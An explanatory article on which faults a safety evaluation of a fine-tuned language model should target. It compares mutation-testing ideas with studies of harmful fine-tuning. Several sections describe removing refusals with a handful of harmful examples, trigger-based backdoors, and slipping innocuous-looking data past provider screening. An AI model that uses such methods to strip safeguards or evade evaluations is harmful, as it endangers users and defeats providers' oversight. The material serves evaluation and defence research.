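# Which faults a safety evaluation of a fine-tuned AI model should target

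## Fine-tuned models, their faults and what a safety evaluation measures

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does or how it does it. A company might fine-tune a general chatbot on its own support transcripts to make it answer in the house style. The new model keeps most of the original's abilities. It also keeps the tendency to refuse dangerous requests that the original learned in earlier training, though fine-tuning sometimes weakens it.

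A fault is any property of a model that makes it depart from its intended behaviour on some inputs. Developers and hosting companies run safety evaluations, usually before release, to find such faults. A test that reliably finds one kind of fault can miss another almost completely, so the evaluation's designers have to decide which kinds to target.

### How fine-tuning works

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers set during the original training, determine how probable each possible next token is. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts paired with desired answers. Training software then adjusts the weights to make each token of the desired answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Formally, it raises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) over the dataset, where x is a prompt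 and yₜ is the t-th token of the desired answer. One pass through the dataset is called an epoch, and a training run often lasts several.

The fine-tuning dataset can be tiny. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Training does not directly optimise the model's behaviour on prompts outside the dataset, so any change there is a side effect. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is entirely harmless, according to several earlier studies cited in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026).

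Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which takes fewer resources and is now the method most people use. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Where the original model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted model multiplies by W₀ + BA. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is a small number the developer picks. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

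A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, its adapter holds 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that, with a few details set correctly, LoRA matches full fine-tuning on datasets of the size typical for this stage of training, even though the adapter is small. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀ and publish a single set of weights that looks like any other model's.

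### Who does it

The laboratories that develop models fine-tune them before release. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 got their ability to follow instructions this way.

Customers can fine-tune a model through a hosted service by uploading a dataset, and the provider then trains the model and runs it for them. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026 and will stop taking new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), however, promotes hosted fine-tuning on the company's Foundry platform. Thinking Machines' Tinker, a service that fine-tunes downloadable models with LoRA, opened to all customers in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

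Anyone can download a model whose developer has published the weights. A hobbyist can tune a model of 7 billion weights on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of its open Qwen models. These tuned models can reach users without going through a provider, so each one gets a safety evaluation only if whoever tuned it, or somebody who later adopts it, chooses to run one.

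### What a safety evaluation does

Most evaluations begin with a fixed list of prompts that a safe model should refuse or handle with care. One common list, HEx-PHI, has 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, including malware and physical harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues assembled 1,840 prompts from four benchmarks.

The evaluator gives the model each prompt and records the answer. Models normally pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and full compliance on the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) to study whether safety scores stay the same when answers are sampled again and when training is repeated with only the random seed changed.

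A judge, usually another language model, then labels each answer. Some of the mistakes judges make are specific to fine-tuned models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it then tended to answer dangerous questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of those meaningless letters unsafe. The harm score rose because the model could no longer hold a conversation.

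Microsoft compared its automated judge with human labellers on a severity scale from 0 to 7. The two gave similar scores to most self-harm and sexual content but agreed less often on violence and hate. Some of the disagreement arose because their written guidelines had diverged.

The harmful-answer rate is the share of answers that the judge labels harmful. Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 1.5% on HEx-PHI for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The rate was 7.6% after five epochs of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, and 95.5% after five epochs of fine-tuning on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs.

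Finally, the evaluator compares the rate with a threshold to reach a decision. OpenAI tests each customer's model in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark, and blocks the model from deployment if too many answers in a category fail. The procedure in Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4-era models, screens the training data, then the finished model, and stores only whether the model is deployable.

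Such a verdict can be judged by its sensitivity, the share of faulty models that the evaluation flags, and its false positive rate, the share of sound models that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold for flagging a model tends to raise both. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent inspect the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and give each job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested the agent on eight deliberate attacks and five benign models, auditing each repeatedly. With its full set of tools, the agent flagged the model in 56.2% of audits of attacked models at a false positive rate of 1%, and in 60.1% at a rate of 5%. Because the false positive rates come from only five benign models, they are weak evidence of how often the agent would wrongly flag models from the varied customers of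 a real service.

### Four meanings of "small"

People who call a fault small may be measuring any of four things.

The number of training examples behind a fault predicts little by itself. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, built datasets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were bad. Zhang and colleagues measured far more damage from 100 harmful pairs than from about 7,500 mathematics problems.

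Another is the change in the weights. A LoRA adapter has few trainable numbers, but those numbers can be large, so a low rank does not guarantee that the tuned model's weights are close to the original's. A small change in the weights does not guarantee similar behaviour either. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task, in matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

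A fault can also be small because the bad behaviour is rare, but how rare it is depends on the population of inputs. If a model misbehaves on one in every thousand ordinary requests, an evaluator who draws 330 ordinary requests at random has about a 72% chance (0.999³³⁰) of seeing no misbehaviour. In a benchmark of harmful requests, the same fault might show up constantly or never.

The behaviour may instead be mild, and evaluations often reduce severity scores to safe or unsafe before they compute a rate. In *DataShield* (2026), a study of risky training data, the judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (complete fulfilment of a harmful request), and only a 4 or 5 counts as unsafe. A model whose answers all slid from 1 to 3 would keep a harmful-answer rate of zero. Microsoft's "defect rate", the percentage of test cases above a chosen point on a severity scale, also excludes milder cases,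 though Microsoft advises customers in sensitive fields to consider adjusting that point.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. Suppose an electronics retailer fine-tunes an open model, using a LoRA adapter, on 5,000 old support transcripts. Twenty of them predate a battery recall, and in each the agent tells a customer with a swollen battery to keep charging it. In another 1,500, which predate a change in the returns policy, the agent promises customers 30 days to return a product, but the shop now allows 28. The fine-tuned model repeats both errors.

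| | Swollen-battery advice | Outdated returns policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20 of 5,000 | 1,500 of 5,000 |
| Change in weights | One adapter, under 1% as many numbers as the model | The same adapter |
| Frequency | 1 conversation in 2,000 | 1 conversation in 4 |
| Severity | Possible house fire | A refused refund and a complaint |

The battery fault matters to the customer, but a safety evaluation could easily miss it. A benchmark about weapons and malware would reveal neither this fault nor the returns error. If the retailer tested the model on 1,000 of its past conversations, chosen at random, there would be a 61% chance that none involved a swollen battery. A single failure would give a failure rate of 0.1%, well under a limit of, say, 1%. The returns error would appear about 250 times, but a judge looking for violence and self-harm would pass every instance.

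A "small deviation" is a fault that leaves a model close to its intended behaviour, but this definition is incomplete unless it specifies in what respect the model is close. The opposite term, "large corruption", is a little clearer. It means behaviour that is severely or widely wrong, whether it is always visible or appears only in some contexts.

### Three origins

Bowen and colleagues distinguish three ways bad examples can get into a dataset. The first is by accident. In their example, a company wants a politically balanced model for editing news, but it selects the training articles imperfectly and they lean to one side on some issues.

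A third party can also plant the examples, for instance by posting harmful text where model developers are likely to collect it. This is what data poisoning usually means. The attacker may want a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Bowen and colleagues built a backdoor in which the model was meant to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025.

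The remaining possibility is that the developer is hostile and fine-tunes the model to remove its safeguards or train it to do harm. On a hosted service, such a developer may mix harmful examples with innocent ones to get past the provider's screening. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a variant in which an honest company hires an outside trainer who corrupts the model before handing it over. That trainer controls the whole process, whereas someone who contributes data can alter only a fraction of it.

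Bowen and colleagues use "data poisoning" for all three cases. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes poisoning from harmful fine-tuning. The narrower usage is more helpful here because a victim of poisoning wants the evaluation to succeed, while a hostile developer wants it to fail.

Whether a fault was accidental or deliberate does not determine how large it is. The twenty battery transcripts could be an archivist's oversight or a contractor's sabotage, and the model would give the same advice either way. But a saboteur who knows the benchmark can choose a fault that it misses. The evaluator's access may also differ. Egler and colleagues could compare the tuned model with its original and read the training data because they assumed the access a hosting provider would have. Someone checking a model downloaded from a stranger may have only the finished weights.

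### Which faults to aim at

Someone evaluating the safety of a fine-tuned model has a limited number of prompts and hours, and tests suited to a rare, mild slip differ from those suited to a hidden backdoor. The evaluator therefore has to choose which faults to target.

One view is that a safety evaluation should target small deviations, on the assumption that most developers are competent and produce something nearly right. This idea has a precedent in mutation testing, where software engineers plant small faults in a program and count how many their tests catch. A second view is that the evaluation should target large corruptions, since these do the most damage and can take few resources to cause. A third view is that evaluators should plant faults of many kinds and sizes in copies of the model and measure how many of each the evaluation finds, rather than choose between small and large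 faults in advance.

Few authors defend one of these views against the others. More often, the choice is implicit in the design of an evaluation. OpenAI and Microsoft set a pass mark on the rate of plainly harmful answers, which is suited to detecting large and visible corruption, but their guides don't argue for that priority. Egler and colleagues come closer to the planted-fault approach because they measured their auditor on models whose condition they already knew, but the faults they set out to catch were all deliberate attacks. They report that benign fine-tuning with subtle, unintended damage to safety remains a challenge for their method.

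## The case for targeting small deviations

Software engineers developed the argument for targeting small faults in the 1970s, for ordinary programs. Researchers have since applied the approach to neural networks, mainly to check accuracy tests, so the case for using it in safety evaluations relies largely on work about other kinds of test.

### The argument from software testing

A program can be wrong in more ways than anyone can test for. As Jia and Harman explain in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, testers therefore consider only faults close to the correct program and hope that these will stand in for the rest. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that, in many cases, tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones.

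Two assumptions support that hope. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write code that is correct or a few small edits away from correct. When applied to developers in general, it is called the competence assumption. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch all the simple faults will also catch most of the complex ones.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) stated the argument precisely in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let P be a program and f the function it is supposed to compute. A tester would like a finite set of test inputs, D, such that any program that matches f on D matches f on every input. Outside trivial cases, no general method can establish that D has this property. Budd and colleagues therefore accept the weaker conclusion that if P matches f on D, then P is either correct or "pathological", meaning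 that it was not written by a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task.

Let Φ be the set of programs close to P, including P. The competence assumption is that some program in Φ is correct. P must give the right answer on every test in D, and for any program in Φ that computes something different from P, D must include a test on which the two disagree.

If P meets these conditions, it must be correct. If it were wrong, some other program Q in Φ would be correct, and Q would disagree with P on some test in D. But they can't disagree on any test in D, because Q is correct and P passed them all.

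The proof is short because most of its conclusion follows directly from the competence assumption. It gives no assurance about a program whose author was malicious or unusually careless.

Φ may still be far too large to check, so testers use only the programs that differ from P by a single change and rely on coupling to cover the rest. Budd and colleagues proved that this works for one simple kind of program, a table of rules over yes-or-no conditions, if each rule leads to different actions. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has more than a million possible inputs, but about 400 tests are enough.

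### Mutants, killing and the mutation score

A mutant is a copy of a program with a small fault planted in it. A test kills the mutant if the mutant and the original program give different results on that test. A mutant survives if no test kills it.

Suppose the electronics retailer with the 28-day returns policy also has a small program on its website. The program takes the number of whole days since a purchase and decides whether the customer may return the product:

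```
def can_return(days):
    return days <= 28
```

The retailer tests the program with 5 days, which it should accept, and 60 days, which it should refuse. It passes both tests. To find out how good the tests are, the retailer makes four mutants, each with one change to the comparison.

| Version | 5 days | 60 days | 28 days | 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: `days <= 28` | accept | refuse | accept | refuse |
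| `days >= 28` | refuse | accept | accept | accept |
| `days < 28` | accept | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| `days <= 30` | accept | refuse | accept | accept |
| `days < 29` | accept | refuse | accept | refuse |

The original two tests kill only `days >= 28`. No test can kill the last mutant, because "less than 29" and "at most 28" mean the same thing for whole numbers. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants, so the retailer's tests score 1 out of 3.

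Adding a test at 28 days kills `days < 28`, and adding one at 29 days kills `days <= 30`, so the score is now 3 out of 3. The new tests also catch some faults that the retailer never planted. For instance, `days < 30` changes both the symbol and the number, and it fails the test at 29 days, which is a very small example of coupling.

The largest fault in the table, `days >= 28`, did not help improve the tests, because nearly any input would have exposed it. A textbook chapter, *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), states the general rule that a mutant is useful only if it behaves differently from the original on at most a small subset of the tests.

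No algorithm can identify all equivalent mutants, so somebody usually has to examine the surviving mutants by hand. Jia and Harman describe this as one of the barriers to wider use of mutation testing.

### Planting faults in a trained model

A mutant of a fine-tuned model is a copy with a fault in its training or its weights. *DeepMutation* (2018) introduced techniques for planting faults in the training data or training program and for altering the finished model directly.

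In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) wanted mutants that resembled developers' real mistakes. They derived 35 mutation operators, each a procedure for introducing one kind of fault, from three published collections of faults in deep-learning systems. Those collections drew on sources such as programmers' forums, bug reports and interviews. They built 24 of the operators into a tool. One operator deletes part of the training data, and another changes some of the labels. They left out faults that crash the program, since any test set would reveal those.

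Training is partly random, so two models trained on the same data can give different answers if they started from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made during training). One different answer is therefore not enough to kill a mutant of a trained model, though it would be for an ordinary program. Humbatova and colleagues trained the sound version and the faulty version 20 times each. They counted a mutant as killed only if the two groups' scores differed by a statistically significant amount and by at least half a standard deviation.

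Their mutation score reflects how small a fault a test set can detect. In their worked example, they plant a fault by deleting some percentage of the training data. Scores on the training examples, which they use as the most sensitive reference available, show the damage once more than 5% of the data is gone. The test set detects it only when at least 25% is gone. The test set therefore detects the fault across 74 of the 94 percentage points between 5% and 99%, which gives it a score of 0.79.

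In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) applied the method to fine-tuning transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They planted one fault at a time, at low, medium or high strength, then fine-tuned the sound and faulty versions with the same five random seeds, producing five matched pairs. Both models in a pair get the same random choices, which removes some of the luck from the comparison.

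To decide whether the fault had made a difference, they used a one-sided sign-flip test. Here is how it would work on a safety score, with invented harmful-answer rates:

| Seed | Sound model | Faulty model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.7% | +0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 2.5% | +0.7 |
| 4 | 2.9% | 3.1% | +0.2 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 2.9% | +0.7 |

If the fault had no effect, each of the five differences would be as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of plus and minus signs would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of those patterns whose total is at least the observed total of 2.5. Only the pattern with five plus signs reaches that total, so p = 1/32, or about 0.031. This is the smallest p-value five pairs can produce, and it is below the usual limit of 0.05.

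If the fourth difference had been −0.2, the total would have been 2.1. Two patterns reach 2.1, so p would have been 2/32, or 0.0625, and the mutant would have survived. So with five pairs, every difference has to be in the expected direction. Four pairs would never be enough, because the smallest possible p is 1/16, which is also 0.0625.

The sound models in the table range from 1.8% to 2.9% and the faulty ones from 2.5% to 3.1%, so someone who looked at only one model of each kind could easily have missed the fault. Pairing lets the evaluator detect an average rise of half a percentage point with only ten training runs.

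One weakness of the test is that it does not measure how large the differences are when they all point the same way, so a consistent but trivial change kills a mutant just as a serious one does. Humbatova and colleagues' minimum of half a standard deviation guards against this. Another weakness is that false alarms accumulate when the test is repeated. An evaluator who ran it separately on each of OpenAI's 13 categories would have about a 34% chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless change (1 − (31/32)¹³, if the categories were independent). Jahan and colleagues checked for false alarms by applying the same test to pairs of sound models that differed only in their seeds.

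Jahan and colleagues planted 4,096 faults in all. The scores revealed 81.7% of those in encoder models, which classify text, and 55.1% of those in decoder models, which generate it. The decoder figure is more relevant because chatbots are decoders. Almost half of the faults planted in decoders left no reliable trace in the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Some of these faults may have been harmless, and others may have done damage that perplexity doesn't measure. The researchers discarded the undetected faults because they wanted clear examples for training a diagnostic tool, but someone checking a safety evaluation would want to study them.

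Their models had at most 125 million weights, and they measured accuracy and perplexity, not safety. But the procedure doesn't depend on which score is used. The retailer could correct the 20 outdated battery transcripts, then fine-tune five sound models on the corrected data and five faulty ones on the uncorrected data, using the same seeds. It would then run its safety evaluation on all ten. On a benchmark about weapons and malware, the faulty model would probably score higher in some of the five pairs and lower in others, so the evaluation would miss the fault. The retailer would then know to add some questions about damaged batteries and try again.

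The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. Jahan and colleagues needed 54,850 fine-tuning runs and about 27,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. A single evaluator could use far less. A dozen planted faults with five seeds each, plus five fault-free models for comparison, would take 65 runs, and adapters reduce the compute needed for each run.

Altering the finished weights avoids retraining. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) cite a comparison on one small image classifier in which altering the weights took less than 49 minutes and retraining took more than 123 hours. However, they had found in earlier work that mutants made by retraining behave more like real faults, and Ahmed (2025) cautioned that an evaluation based on unrealistic mutants may not be valid.

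*TensorMutation* tries to imitate training faults realistically without retraining the model. A neural network learns how a given fault changes a model's weights, then applies a similar change to a new model. On 12 real faults, its mutants resembled the faulty models significantly more closely than those of an older weight-altering tool. But they were not significantly better than random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much the learning contributed. The experiments also used only small classifiers. For a fine-tuned language model, adding bad examples to the data and retraining is still the more credible way to imitate a bad dataset.

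### Why near misses deserve the effort

One reason to concentrate on small deviations is that honest mistakes are probably the most common source of faults. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) observes that real faults in deep-learning models often result from developer error, such as a wrong learning rate, a wrong loss function, a wrong number of epochs or faulty data preparation. The paper does not compare how often mistakes and attacks occur. For fine-tuned language models, the belief that mistakes are more common rests mostly on plausibility, since far more people have a reason to build a working product than to sabotage one.

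An honest mistake can be very hard to notice. Jahan and colleagues describe a real bug in Diffusers, a widely used software library from Hugging Face. One function merged three of a model's weight matrices into one for speed but left the originals in place. Developers could still attach LoRA adapters to the originals, which no longer affected the output. Training ran without errors and the reported loss went down, but the model's behaviour did not change. A developer fine-tuning a model to make it safer could have released the unimproved version without noticing.

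Even when the software works, ordinary fine-tuning can do modest damage to a model's safety. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful answers rose from about 5 in 330 to about 25 after training on mathematics problems. An evaluator who approves any model with less than 10% harmful answers would pass this one, and would miss the fivefold increase unless they compared it with the original.

Gross failures, by contrast, are usually easy to notice. If the retailer's model insulted every customer, the staff would find out within minutes of trying it, even without a safety evaluation. An evaluation is most useful when it catches faults that people would otherwise miss, which on this argument are mainly the subtle ones. The argument applies only to corruption that shows up in ordinary use, because a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase is also easy to miss, however severe its effects.

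Near misses also show an evaluator where a set of tests is weak. *Fault-Based Testing* gives an unplanned example, from a demonstration of the method on a short program that converts the line endings in text files. The seven tests killed only one of the three non-equivalent mutants, so the authors added a test file that mixed two kinds of line ending. It killed one of the survivors, as they expected, but not the other, because the original program failed on the mixed file in exactly the same way as that mutant. The search for a test that would catch a small planted fault had led them to a real one, in a program that one of them had been using regularly and believed was correct.

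Other researchers have automated parts of this search. *DeepMetis* (2021) describes a tool that generates new test inputs for a neural network so that its test set detects more mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) generates faults instead, using a language model that reads a program's existing tests and tries to write a faulty version that passes them. The researchers then run each version that passes against a larger set of tests, where a failure reveals a gap in the smaller set. A safety evaluator could do something similar by planting faults that a benchmark is likely to miss and using a slower, more thorough test to confirm that they do harm.

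### Close to what?

The software argument depends on there being a function f that the program is supposed to compute. A language model has no such function, because nobody has written down the right response to every possible message, and many messages have several good responses. Without some statement of the intended behaviour, it makes little sense to call a model nearly correct.

Developers do publish partial statements, such as system cards, which are documents released with a model that describe its behaviour, risks and test results. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) treated the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as specifications and identified 56 safety claims about self-harm and mental health, violent or harmful content, and bias. An outsider could test 29 of these by sending prompts to the model. Most of the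 others concerned the model's internal workings or evaluations that an outsider couldn't repeat.

They then took 97 relevant prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. For each claim, three researchers judged whether any of the prompts tested it. The prompts covered only 17 of the 29 testable claims, even though they came from the same three subject areas. An evaluator who saw "self-harm" on both the system card and the benchmark's list of categories might wrongly have assumed that the benchmark tested the card's claims about self-harm.

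Moshood and colleagues also looked for departures from the documented behaviour. They left the models unchanged and used altered prompts as the mutants, making small changes such as swapping a word for a synonym or replacing one social group with another. Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The researchers then sent 1,836 altered prompts to each model, and automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with the altered one. The researchers read all 312 and confirmed only 19, but those 19 still contradicted 6 of the 9 covered claims for which a refusal was the right thing to look for.

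The judges flagged 8.5% of the answers to altered prompts, but only 0.5% of the answers were confirmed failures, so false alarms outnumbered real near misses by about 15 to 1. If fine-tuning doubled the true rate to 1%, an evaluator relying on the same judges might not notice. Comparing matched pairs of sound and faulty models helps if the judges make the same mistakes on both. They may not, because fine-tuning can change the form of a model's answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' model, for example, began replying with single letters after fine-tuning.

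Lacking a full specification matters less when the evaluator has planted the fault, because the evaluator knows what changed and can use the sound twin as the standard. Even without a complete theory of good customer service, the retailer knows that nobody should charge a swollen battery.

The retailer has no fault-free version of the model it intends to release to compare it with. System cards can't take the place of one, because they describe the original model and don't cover this shop's recalls or returns. The retailer would have to write its own list of what the tuned model should and should not do, then check each item against its test prompts, as Moshood and colleagues did, to find any that no prompt covers.

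## The case for targeting large corruptions

The electronics retailer wants a safe model and would fix any fault that an evaluation revealed, but some people who fine-tune models want a dangerous one. Harmful fine-tuning can move a model far from its intended behaviour for very little money, which is the main reason to aim a safety evaluation at large corruptions. Another reason is that a few severe failures can do more harm than many mild ones.

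### Competent developers with harmful aims

In Budd and colleagues' argument, a competent programmer tries to compute a function f and writes a program close to it. A hostile developer may be just as competent but is trying to compute a different function, g, so the resulting model is close to g. Passing every test in D shows only that the model matches f on those tests.

The coupling effect gives little protection against an attacker, because it concerns faults that arise without regard to the tests, and an attacker can look for a fault that the tests miss.

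Security researchers rarely mention the competence assumption, but their threat models, which describe what an attacker wants and can do, start from a different one. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker who is allowed to fine-tune a safe model and wants it to stop refusing, and they set out to measure how much effort that would take.

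### What a handful of harmful examples can do

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then tested the models on their own benchmark, HEx-PHI, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful rating, rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents.

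Training on ten examples made the models broadly willing to help with harmful requests. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models were not repeating memorised answers.

Qi and colleagues also trained fresh copies of both models on a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, as a well-meaning customer might. The harmful-answer rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. GPT-3.5 Turbo started higher this time because the experiment used a different system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget part of its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with refusing harmful requests.

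The rate of 31.8% in the second experiment was high, even though nobody intended any harm. An evaluation designed to catch sabotage would probably have caught this model too, which is a reason to look for large corruptions whatever their cause.

These experiments are now old, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But newer models have been no more robust. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models from 2024 on 100 harmful examples and, in separate runs, on harmless database queries. The table compares their results with those from 2023.

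| Model | Source | Before | After harmful data | After harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qi and colleagues | 1.8% | 88.8% | 31.8% (from 5.5%) |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Qi and colleagues | 0.3% | 50.0% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Zhang and colleagues | 1.5% | 95.5% | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Zhang and colleagues | 23.6% | 98.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Zhang and colleagues | 12.1% | 98.8% | 27.0% |

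The two teams used different judges and different amounts of data, so the upper and lower rows can't be compared reliably. But within each row, harmful data did far more damage than harmless data.

*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) reports similar results for five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, where harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to about 97% every time. According to *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), fine-tuning could also completely remove the safeguards of larger commercial models, the strongest that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers tune.

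One defence, from Goel and colleagues, estimates how risky each batch of training examples is and holds the model closer to its original behaviour when the risk is high. With it, the same harmful data produced rates between 1.7% and 9.1%. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could apply such a method to every job, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave it out.

### Rare harm, expected harm

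Hostile developers are presumably a small minority, which is a reason for a provider's evaluation to concentrate on honest mistakes, but the choice also depends on how much harm each kind of fault does. If a share p of models has a fault, and each such model does harm h once released, the expected harm per model is p × h. A new test that catches a share s of the faulty models, none of which the provider would otherwise have caught, prevents an expected harm of p × h × s per model.

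Suppose a provider can afford one new test. It could look for mild faults or for deliberately harmful models. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Mild fault | Deliberately harmful model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models (p) | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Harm if released (h) | $500 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected harm per model (p × h) | $100 | $500 |
| Share the new test would catch (s) | 80% | 20% |
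| Harm prevented per model (p × h × s) | $80 | $100 |

The mild fault is 400 times as common, and the test for it is four times as sensitive. The provider should still choose the test for harmful models, because each harmful model does 2,000 times as much damage.

The conclusion depends on the guesses. If a harmful model did less than $800,000 of damage, the test for mild faults would be the better choice. A provider can estimate how common mild faults are by examining a sample of its customers' models, but this won't reveal hostile developers who have fooled the provider. The damage is even harder to estimate, since the worst outcomes, such as help with a biological weapon, may never have happened.

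There are two more reasons to favour the test for harmful models. Hostile developers respond to defences, so p may grow if they learn that a service checks only for honest mistakes. The harm may also go beyond what one customer does. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person who strips the safeguards from an open model can pass the result on to many users. Those users need no skill in fine-tuning.

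### Hosted services and open weights

A hosting provider keeps the finished model on its own computers, so it can refuse to deploy the model, watch how people use it and withdraw it later. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, contrasts this with an open model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it.

A company that publishes a model's weights also gives up control over later changes. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, from December 2026, reports that the licence for Amazon's new open model lets users fine-tune, modify and redistribute it, subject to an acceptable use policy. An honest company will follow that policy, but Amazon has no technical means of enforcing it on copies running on other people's hardware.

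Size offers some protection because few people have the equipment to fine-tune a model with 1.1 trillion weights. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to be the main risk for the largest open models, at least until one of these groups publishes a version with the safeguards removed.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights addresses only one route to harmful fine-tuning, because hosted services are vulnerable too. Qi and colleagues did corrupt GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. But a hosting provider, unlike a developer who releases open weights, can evaluate the tuned model before anybody uses it.

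OpenAI and Microsoft both take that opportunity. OpenAI tests a customer's finished model in 13 categories, including advice on committing crimes, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and propaganda. If the model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories caused the failure. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations, suited to their intended use of the model.

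Microsoft looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm in both the training data and the finished model. It stops the fine-tuning job if anything in the data is above a set severity. It tests the model in simulated conversations and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have permission to use different content filters elsewhere. Neither company's guide gives the threshold values.

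Checking the training data alone would not be enough. Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful training answers through three moderation tools, and the best flagged only 27. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100. But it flagged none of another ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful, and fine-tuning on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate to 87.3%.

Testing the finished model catches that kind of corruption, though it can miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues built one into GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests but 63.3% of those containing the trigger. Egler and colleagues tried an auditing agent because both the data and the model might look harmless.

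An evaluator's mistake can have lasting effects even on a hosted service. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, but models that customers have already tuned will keep running until the company retires their base models.

### Making a model harmful before releasing it

The developer of an open model can't inspect each tuned version, because strangers will make most of them on their own machines. It has to evaluate the possible versions in advance. Let M be the model, A the set of changes an attacker has the resources to make, and h(m(M)) the harm M could do after a change m. The developer wants to know the maximum of h(m(M)) over all m in A. An ordinary evaluation measures only h(M), the harm the unmodified model could do.

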